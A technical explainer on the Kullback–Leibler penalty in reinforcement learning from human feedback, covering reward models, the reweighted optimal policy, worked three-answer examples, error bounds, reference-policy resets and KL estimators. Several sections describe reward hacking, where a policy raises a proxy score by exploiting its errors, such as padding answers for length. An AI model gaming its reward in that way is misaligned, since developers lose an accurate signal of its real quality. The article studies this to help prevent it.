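# The Kullback–Leibler penalty in reinforcement learning: limiting reward hacking and keeping text readable

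## Rewards, policies and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Developers add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to the training objective when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier, fixed version. Developers use it because rewards for text are imperfect, and a model can raise its score while its writing gets worse. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of that method still used the penalty in 2026.

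### Language models as policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens produced so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that ends the response. The version of GPT-2 trained at OpenAI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a response with probability 0.1.

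Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy is the model being trained, written as π(y | x), the probability of a response y given a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a fixed earlier model from which developers measure the policy's drift. Training usually starts from a copy of the reference policy, so the two are identical at the first step.

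### Rewards learned from comparisons

Training requires a numerical reward for every response. For some tasks a program can compute it, for instance by checking a mathematical answer against the known solution. No program can check whether a summary is faithful to its source, and people are too slow to judge every response a policy writes in training. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes per policy but collected at most about 60,000 human judgements for a task.

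The usual way round this is a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and that developers fit to human comparisons. They ask for comparisons because, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments, people have trouble giving consistent absolute grades. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used, a labeller read a Reddit post and two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model began as a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that produced a single number, r(x, y). Its training minimised this loss:

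loss = −ln σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here y₁ is the summary that the labeller chose, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in score into a probability. If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the probability that a person would choose it is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data scored zero on average.

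Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against these scores. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. If two responses score 3 and 1 and the baseline is 2, the update makes the tokens of the first response more probable and those of the second less so. Repeating this over many prompts raises the expected reward E[r(x, y)], the average score over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same credit, so a useless phrase in a high-scoring response becomes more probable along with the rest.

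### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Training maximises the *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, which is how well a response fulfils the designers' intent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers settle for a proxy because human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in a simple algorithm. For example, when the researchers on the summarisation project compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another 73% of the time, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. To estimate the true reward, experimenters use fresh human judges or a stronger "gold" reward model whose scores they treat as correct.

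*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task. For example, labellers comparing chatbot answers tended to choose longer ones, which were often more complete, so the reward model gives extra points for length. If someone asks when the library opens on Sunday, "It opens at ten" scores lower than a reply that repeats the question, describes the building, lists the weekday hours and ends with good wishes. Reinforcement learning makes the longer replies more frequent, which raises the proxy reward but makes the opening time harder to find.

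Real reward models are also biased by length, though not always in favour of longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A scorer unaffected by length would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, padded or not, but none of the five did. The oldest model performed at chance on the unpadded solutions but ranked the padded correct ones above the incorrect ones at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bonus for length, penalised wordiness instead and could rank a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

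Length is also partly a legitimate signal, which makes the error hard to remove. The policies in the summarisation experiments learned to write longer summaries, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones about five percentage points less often, but they still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. A reward for length can thus be right only up to a point. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe the resulting pattern, in which the true and proxy rewards both rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Training past that point is called *over-optimisation*.

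In the same work, Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. For example, suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but its proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that choose actions by probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

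By that standard, nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, but training may not reach the bad policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome, as occurring when the optimised policy earns a lower true reward than a chosen base policy. The library chatbot would count as a case of reward hacking only if its replies became worse than those of the model it started from. This narrower definition suits the KL penalty well because it treats the quality of an existing policy as a known level that training should not fall below.

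### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

Keeping a policy close to its reference requires a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Put as a procedure: draw responses from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

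Suppose that only two responses are possible. The policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The second term is negative because the policy produces that response less often than the reference does. The sum is never negative, even when some of its terms are.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the reference first, the same numbers give 0.511 nats. The gap is wider when a response is rare under one distribution and common under the other. If the reference produces a response once in a thousand times and the policy produces it half the time, the divergence is 2.76 nats with the policy first and only 0.69 with the reference first. The KL penalty normally puts the policy first, an order known as reverse KL. Lambert notes that this order heavily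 penalizes putting substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference. Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", although a true distance would be the same in both directions.

Nobody can sum over every possible response of a real model. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, however, so the divergence splits into one part per token, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out:

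KL(π, π_ref) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | h), π_ref(· | h) ) ]

The sum runs over the positions in the response, h is the prompt plus the tokens before that position, and the expectation E is over responses drawn from the policy. Each inner term compares two distributions over the next token. For example, a response might have two tokens, with the first choice being the 0.9-and-0.1 case above. If the more likely first token is drawn, the second choice has the same probabilities as the first; if the other is drawn, the policy and the reference assign identical probabilities to what follows. The total is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699 nats, because the second choice adds to the divergence only after the more likely first token, which the policy draws 90% of the time.

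The divergence for a whole response is the sum of its per-token terms, so the total is hard to interpret without the response's length. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. This averages a third of a nat per token, roughly the divergence in the two-response example. In practice, training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses.

### The penalised objective

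With these pieces the objective takes one line. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and at a very large β the policy hardly moves from the reference. The *KL penalty* is the whole second term.

Both OpenAI teams applied the penalty by changing the reward of each sampled response to r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Averaged over responses sampled from π, the logarithm equals the KL divergence. Suppose β is 0.1, and the padded library reply scores 2.0 but has become 148 times as probable as it was under the reference. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is about 0.5 and the net score is about 1.5. A plain reply that scores 1.6, and whose probability has not changed, now ranks higher. The result also depends on the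 scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory that penalises a system's deviation from its uncontrolled behaviour. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) took this approach, building on work by Todorov. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences, applying it to melodies, and *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) treated it more fully. Ziegler and colleagues followed that work when they fine-tuned GPT-2.

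Developers use the penalty to limit exploitation of the reward and to keep the text readable. A reward model is trained on a particular range of responses, often samples from the reference policy, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that range. Readable text is fluent and understandable to a person, but not necessarily true or honest. A reward may not measure readability. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, for example, labellers judged whether the continuation of a book excerpt was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Lambert's examples of training that has gone wrong include repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters.

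Lists of the penalty's purposes vary somewhat. Amini and colleagues name these two, while Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, add the prevention of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model acquired earlier. Stiennon and colleagues also wanted to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs. That effect becomes visible when the penalty is split in two:

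−β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[ ln π_ref(y | x) ]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are, so the first part rewards variety. The second part rewards text to which the reference assigns high probability. Neither part measures quality. The penalty is as large for an excellent answer that the reference would almost never have written as for an equally improbable exploit, and it is very small for an exploit that the reference already produces often.

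## Why staying close to a reference policy limits reward hacking

Under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each response to a prompt a probability exactly proportional to its probability under the reference times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. An exploit that the reference almost never produces therefore becomes likely only if its reward advantage is large compared with β.

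### The best policy is a reweighted reference

For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The reward r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The quantities in square brackets are positive but generally do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution, π*:

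Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing Z · π*(y) in place of the bracket turns the objective into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Training changes π but not Z or π*. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective reaches its maximum of β · ln Z there.

Lambert derives the result in this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gets the same formula by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. This derivation shows that, at the optimum, the penalised reward, r(y) − β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ), is the same for every response. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, shifting probability towards it would improve the objective.

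Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. It cancels out of the ratio between two responses, however, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse reward hacking in image generators:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a good one, a dull one and an exploit. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.30, 0.699 and 0.001, respectively. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 5, but the exploit is worthless, so their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

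At β = 1, the good answer's weight is 0.30 × e = 0.815, the dull answer's is 0.699 × 1 = 0.699, and the exploit's is 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148. These add up to 1.663, and dividing by that total gives shares of 49%, 42% and 9%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| Policy | Good | Dull | Exploit | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
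| β = 2 | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| β = 1 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 9% | 3% | 88% | 5.8 | 4.50 | 0.09 |

As the penalty coefficient β falls, the average proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then collapses. Lowering β increases an answer's share as long as its proxy reward is above the policy's average. The good answer's share therefore peaks near β = 0.97, where the average reaches that answer's proxy reward of 1. At lower values of β, the exploit raises the average above 1, and the good answer loses share.

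The two answers are equally likely when 0.30 · exp(1/β) = 0.001 · exp(5/β). This gives exp(4/β) = 300, so β = 4 / ln 300, or about 0.70, and each answer then has a probability of 39%. The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's probability from 9% to 88%.

At β = 1, the exploit is 89 times as probable as under the reference, so its penalty is ln 89, or about 4.49, and its penalised reward is 5 − 4.49 = 0.51. The good answer is 1.63 times as probable as under the reference, so its penalty is about 0.49, and its penalised reward is also 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, as the equal-reward property requires.

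The formula gives the optimal policy, but a real training run may stop short of it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this using a reward they knew exactly, the output of a classifier that judged whether text was positive. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

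### Familiar outputs and rare outputs

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how a reward model trained on the reference policy's samples loses accuracy as the policy changes. At first, the reward model's scores agree with the gold reward because the policy's responses still resemble those in the comparison data. The KL penalty slows the policy's later move toward responses that the data barely cover, where the two rewards diverge.

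Ziegler and colleagues also retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, adding new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. In summarisation, labellers preferred the resulting policy about two thirds of the time to one whose reward model had seen only the original model's samples, and which often wrote inaccurate summaries. In the style tasks, the extra data made no difference. All the summarisation policies were trained with a KL penalty, so the penalty alone had not kept the reward model accurate enough for that task.

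The penalty would give some protection even if the reward model's errors were unrelated to its training data, because it raises the reward that a rare response needs. A response that is k times rarer than another under the reference policy needs a reward advantage of β · ln k to become equally likely under the optimal policy. The exploit in the example is 300 times rarer than the good answer, so it needs an advantage of 5.7β. Its advantage is 4, which is too small at β = 1 but more than enough at β = 0.5. With the same advantage, an exploit a thousand times rarer still would not become as likely as the good answer until β fell to 0.32.

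This protection disappears when the exploit is common. If the reference produced the exploit 5% of the time, and the dull answer correspondingly less often, the exploit would already be as likely as the good answer at β = 2.2. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compared rare and common exploits exactly in a toy model with five outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 under the reference. When the proxy overrated two outputs that the reference rarely produced, weakening the penalty first raised the true reward to about 0.67 and later lowered it to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error was instead on an output that the reference produced half the time, weakening the penalty lowered the true reward from the start.

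The KL penalty also discourages good answers that are rare under the reference policy, so He and colleagues apply it only to samples whose proxy score looks suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other reward models. In their image experiments, penalising roughly 10% of the samples was enough to prevent reward hacking.

### A bound on the proxy's error

The maximum value β · ln Z also yields a general limit on how far the proxy can mislead. Let e(y) be the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The derivation above works for any function of the response, so e can replace r, and 1/λ can replace β. No policy can then push E[e] − KL/λ above (1/λ) · ln E_ref[exp(λ · e)], where E_ref is the average over the reference's responses. Rearranged, for every policy π and every λ > 0,

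E[e] ≤ ( KL(π, π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λ · e)] ) / λ

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from probability theory, and its two terms correspond to the two kinds of protection just described. The logarithmic term is small when the proxy is accurate on the outputs the reference policy usually produces. An output with a large error adds little to this term if the reference policy produces it rarely enough. The KL term limits how much probability the trained policy can have moved onto such outputs.

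In the three-answer example, only the exploit has an error, which is 5. At β = 1, the exploit has a 9% share, so the average error is 0.45, and the bound with λ = 1 is 0.57. At β = 0.5, the average error is 4.42 and the bound with λ = 2 is 4.46, so the bound can be very close to the average error.

A simpler version follows if large errors are rare enough under the reference. An error is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, after subtracting its mean, ln E_ref[exp(λ · e)] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly, its extremes are no more frequent than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For an error centred in this way, the bound becomes KL/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice of λ is √(2 · KL)/σ, which gives

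E[e] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 0.5, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 2 nats can have an average error of at most 1 point, and one at 8 nats at most 2 points. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the inequality for rewards, and the same proof covers errors. For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence.

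Wahi gives a version of the bound for errors that stay within an interval of width M. The policy's average error can exceed the reference policy's by at most M · √(KL/2). If a program marks answers as pass or fail and sometimes passes a wrong one, M is 1. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the share of answers wrongly passed can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which is no restriction because a share can't rise by more than that.

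All these bounds depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The reference average of exp(λ · e) must be finite, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can be infinite when the error is heavy-tailed. Estimating σ requires the true reward, and the rare errors that matter most seldom appear in a sample. A developer who drew 200 answers from the reference in the example would have an 82% chance of missing the exploit, and the proxy would then look perfect. The centred version also measures only the error that training adds, so it leaves out any undeserved reward that the reference's answers already receive.

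The true reward can fall even when the bound holds. Mroueh points out that the same inequality also caps the improvement in any sub-Gaussian reward, and that no algorithm can exceed this cap at a given KL divergence. The divergence also does not indicate whether the policy moved in a good direction. In a counterexample from Wahi, the reference chooses evenly among three outputs and the proxy overrates one of them by 1 point, so the average error is 0.33. A policy that chooses the overrated output less often, with a divergence of 0.28 nats from the reference, lowers the error to 0.15, while a policy that chooses it more often, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats, raises the error to 0.40.

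Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for rewards that a program computes. A correction that uses only the training record (the policy, its responses and the program's verdicts) cannot guarantee that fewer wrong answers pass without also risking fewer correct answers, because the record would look the same if the two groups were swapped. A KL penalty uses no other information about correctness, so the limit applies to it too.

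### Entropy and collapse onto one output

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however small the margin. In the three-answer example, an exploit that scored 1.01 would displace the good answer as completely as one that scored 5. With the penalty at β = 1, the exploit that scored 1.01 would get less than 0.2% of the probability.

Part of this resistance comes from the penalty's entropy term, β · H(π). Both OpenAI teams said the penalty acts like an entropy bonus, and Stiennon and colleagues also wanted it to encourage exploration, since a policy that keeps trying different responses can learn how they score. Entropy alone would favour an even spread over all strings of tokens, most of which are gibberish, but the penalty's other term counters this. Together the two terms preserve the reference's proportions among equally rewarded responses.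 If two greetings earn the same reward and the reference produces them in a ratio of 60 to 40, so does π*.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every output some probability, π* does too, and concludes that the penalty rules out collapse. This guarantee is weak. At β = 0.25, all three answers in the example remain possible, but the exploit has 99.996% of the probability.

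Collapse can also happen when the network is unable to represent π*. Training then moves towards the best policy the network can represent, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a small β favours narrow policies. For example, a network might be able to represent only two policies. One gives varied answers, passes a test 90% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference. The other repeats a few safe answers, passes 95% of the time and has a divergence of 4 nats. Their penalised scores are 0.90 − β and 0.95 − 4β, so the repetitive policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.017.

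The direction of the divergence adds to the problem. Maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π, π*), where π is the policy being trained and π* is the optimal policy for that objective. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this order allows the policy to miss alternatives. If π* is split evenly between two solutions, a policy that produces only one of them has a divergence of just 0.69 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π*, π), would be infinite, but computing it requires samples from π*, which are hard to obtain.

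*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analysed planning tasks and found that output diversity declined continuously without a KL term. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. This trade-off can help generalisation if the base model used as the reference is already capable, but it can hold back learning if that model is weak.

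### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule takes the probability of each possibility before seeing some evidence (the *prior*), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true (the *likelihood*), and rescales the results to give the *posterior*. In penalised training, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, π* is the posterior, and the evidence is the assumption that the output is good according to the reward.

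A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the derivation requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward meets this requirement without changing π*. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the prior odds favour the good answer over the exploit by 300 to 1. The reward model's evidence favours the exploit by e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. Dividing 300 by 55 gives odds of about 5.5 to 1 for the good answer, which matches its 49% share against the exploit's 9%. Lowering β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.5, the evidence favours the exploit by almost 3,000 to 1, which outweighs the prior.

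On this view, plain reward maximisation is a flawed objective for a language model. It treats the model as a rule for choosing the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to produce a range of texts in suitable proportions. Any probability on a response other than the top-scoring one lowers the expected reward, so even with a flawless reward and a perfect search, the optimum would be a model that gives the same answer every time. Korbak and colleagues therefore stress that this problem is separate from reward hacking and poor exploration. They cite loss of fluency or diversity under reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

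Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for wanting only the best output when someone asks for a translation, but they list uses for the full distribution even then. It shows how uncertain the model is, and some methods improve accuracy by sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. The case for only the best output is also weaker when many responses tie for the highest reward, as all correct solutions do under a pass-or-fail check. A policy that always gives the same correct solution then earns the same reward as one that gives a variety of them, so maximising reward alone does not favour either.

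Korbak and colleagues credit the method's success to the divergence term rather than to reward maximisation. They cite two results: training degenerates without the term, and generative distributional control, which moves a model towards a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as penalised training. This comparison does not fully settle the matter, because the target distribution also encodes preferences about the output. Both successful methods therefore combine a preference signal with closeness to the original model.

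The Bayesian view helps with diagnosis because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a model trained at β = 0.5 gives the exploit 88% of the time, training has reached its target, but the target is wrong. Correcting it requires a better reward or a larger β rather than more computing power. By contrast, the shortfall that Ziegler and colleagues measured came from poor approximation, and longer training mostly removed it.

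The separation also gives developers more methods to choose from. They can replace the exponential reward with a strict rule, such as a ban on curses, by setting the probability of every text with a curse to zero and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. They can also approximate a target without changing the model, for instance by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applied the idea during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and found that feedback from the start tended to work better than feedback only in fine-tuning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) redesigns the penalty so that it limits changes in the distribution over correct responses but lets training reduce the probability of incorrect ones.

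Under the Bayesian reading, updating correctly on a misleading score still leads to a bad posterior. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that their account had yet to explain why reward in training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Reweighting produces that pattern in the simple case where proxy scores under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. There, π* raises the average score by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain equals σ · √(2 · KL). Korbak and colleagues say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how large β should be.

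## Choosing the reference policy and computing the penalty

In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, so it determines which responses the trained policy can produce with only a small penalty. Developers then choose the direction of the divergence, how to estimate it from samples, and whether to put the estimate in the reward or the loss. The last two choices interact. One plausible combination has no effect on average, and another pushes the policy away from the reference.

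### The reference policy

Most developers use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy. This is a pretrained model further trained on example responses. Lambert writes that an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from reinforcement learning can also be used. Another option is the base model, which has only been pretrained.

The penalty is small for outputs that the reference policy often produces. A base model continues text in many styles and may follow a question with three more questions, so with a base model as the reference, the penalty would barely discourage the policy from doing the same. A supervised fine-tuned model mostly answers the question. Its outputs are also close to the reward model's training data, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

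Using a reinforcement learning checkpoint as the reference preserves what the earlier run achieved, including any exploit it learned. In the three-answer example, the best policy at β = 1 gives the exploit 9% of the time. If that policy becomes the reference for a second run at β = 1, the exploit rises to 88% in the new best policy. Reweighting twice by exp(r) is the same as reweighting once by exp(2r), so the second run has the same optimum as a single run from the original reference at β = 0.5.

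If the reference gave an output zero probability, the penalty would be infinite and would rule that output out. Language models usually give every token some probability, so the penalty instead discourages an output more strongly the less likely it is under the reference. The reference must also share the policy's vocabulary, since the penalty compares probabilities for the same tokens. The reference needs no training, but it takes up memory, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that running it over every sampled response can take a lot of compute at scale.

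### Refreshing the reference

In long runs, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, and the policy then hardly changes. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) addresses this with a hard reset, which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's running statistics. The penalty is then small again, so the policy can keep changing.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show that if the reference policy is reset after each round and every round reaches its optimum, i rounds at strength β end at the same policy as one run at β/i. In theory, resets therefore only weaken the penalty in stages. In the three-answer example with β = 2, the exploit's probability is 1% after the first round, 9% after the second and 88% after the fourth.

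Their experimental results were better than that. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 62% with a fixed reference and 78% with resets. Resets also helped a larger Pythia model (69% to 76%) and a small Qwen model (54% to 70%), but not a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which stayed at about 82%. On the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets settles the policy in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

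The benefit did not carry over to general instructions, where resetting the reference was half a point better than keeping it fixed for the smallest model, half a point worse for the middle one and 3.6 points worse for the largest.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the reference gradually instead, by making it a running average of the policy's weights:

reference weights ← η · reference weights + (1 − η) · policy weights

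The recommended setting for a moving-average reference is η = 0.99 with one update every ten training steps, so the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. On seven question-answering datasets where the model could use a search engine, the moving reference raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. The rewards in that experiment were reliable, so it does not show how well a moving reference works with an exploitable reward model. Because the reference follows the policy, it limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far it eventually goes.

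### Drift since the last update

Many training algorithms contain another limit on how much the policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates a batch of responses and is then trained on them over several updates. For each token, PPO divides the current probability by the probability under π_old, the policy that generated the batch. It clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a good token's probability more than 20% above its value under π_old doesn't improve the training objective any further for that batch.

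*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that π_old is updated throughout training, while the reference usually stays fixed. Small changes that clipping allows can therefore compound into a large one. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and that probability rises by 20% with each of twenty batches, it ends at 0.38 without ever being clipped. The penalty for that token, measured against the reference, is then β times 3.6 nats.

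### Reverse or forward KL

The usual reverse KL, KL(π, π_ref), penalizes the policy for producing text that the reference rarely produces. Forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), penalizes it for lowering the probability of text that the reference often produces. Some papers swap these names, so readers have to check which distribution comes first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(π_ref, π) "reverse", and *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π, π_ref) "forward".

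The difference matters for reward hacking. Tang and Munos give the best policy under a forward penalty as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, λ is just above 5, and the exploit gets 79%, the dull answer 14% and the good answer 7%. The reverse penalty at the same β held the exploit to 9%. The forward penalty restrains the exploit so little because it weights each answer by its probability under the reference, and the exploit's is one in a thousand.

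Forward KL is better suited to preserving what a model could already do. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found a strong correlation (R² = 0.96) between loss of performance on old tasks and the forward divergence from the initial model, even though they measured the divergence only on new-task prompts. Zhang and Ba compared the two directions in their search experiments, computing each divergence mostly from the full next-token probabilities. Forward KL reached an average accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 36.4% for reverse KL, and kept the policy's outputs more varied for most of training. Adding a term that encouraged variety raised reverse KL's accuracy to 42.5%. Forward KL is therefore at least competitive when rewards are dependable, but by the calculation above, reverse KL is the better choice if the main worry is a rare exploit with a very high score.

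### Estimating the divergence from samples

The policy writes a response, and software runs both models once over the finished text to get the probability that each assigns to every token in it. For each token, let w = π_ref / π. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses estimators that practitioners now call k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = −ln w

k2 = ½ · (ln w)²

k3 = w − 1 − ln w

The first is the definition of the divergence applied to one sample. The second approximates it when the two policies are close. The third adds w − 1, whose average is zero because the reference's probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, the policy's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference's are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives these values:

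| Estimator | Likelier response (90%) | Other response (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

The true divergence is 0.368 nats, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is too low here. A batch average of k1 can be negative, although a divergence cannot. k3 is never negative, since ln w is at most w − 1.

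*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this property and a lower variance as the reasons for using k3. The lower variance depends on the policies being close, and in the table k3 is slightly noisier than k1. If the policy's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the true divergence would be 0.005, and the standard deviation would be 0.1 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3.

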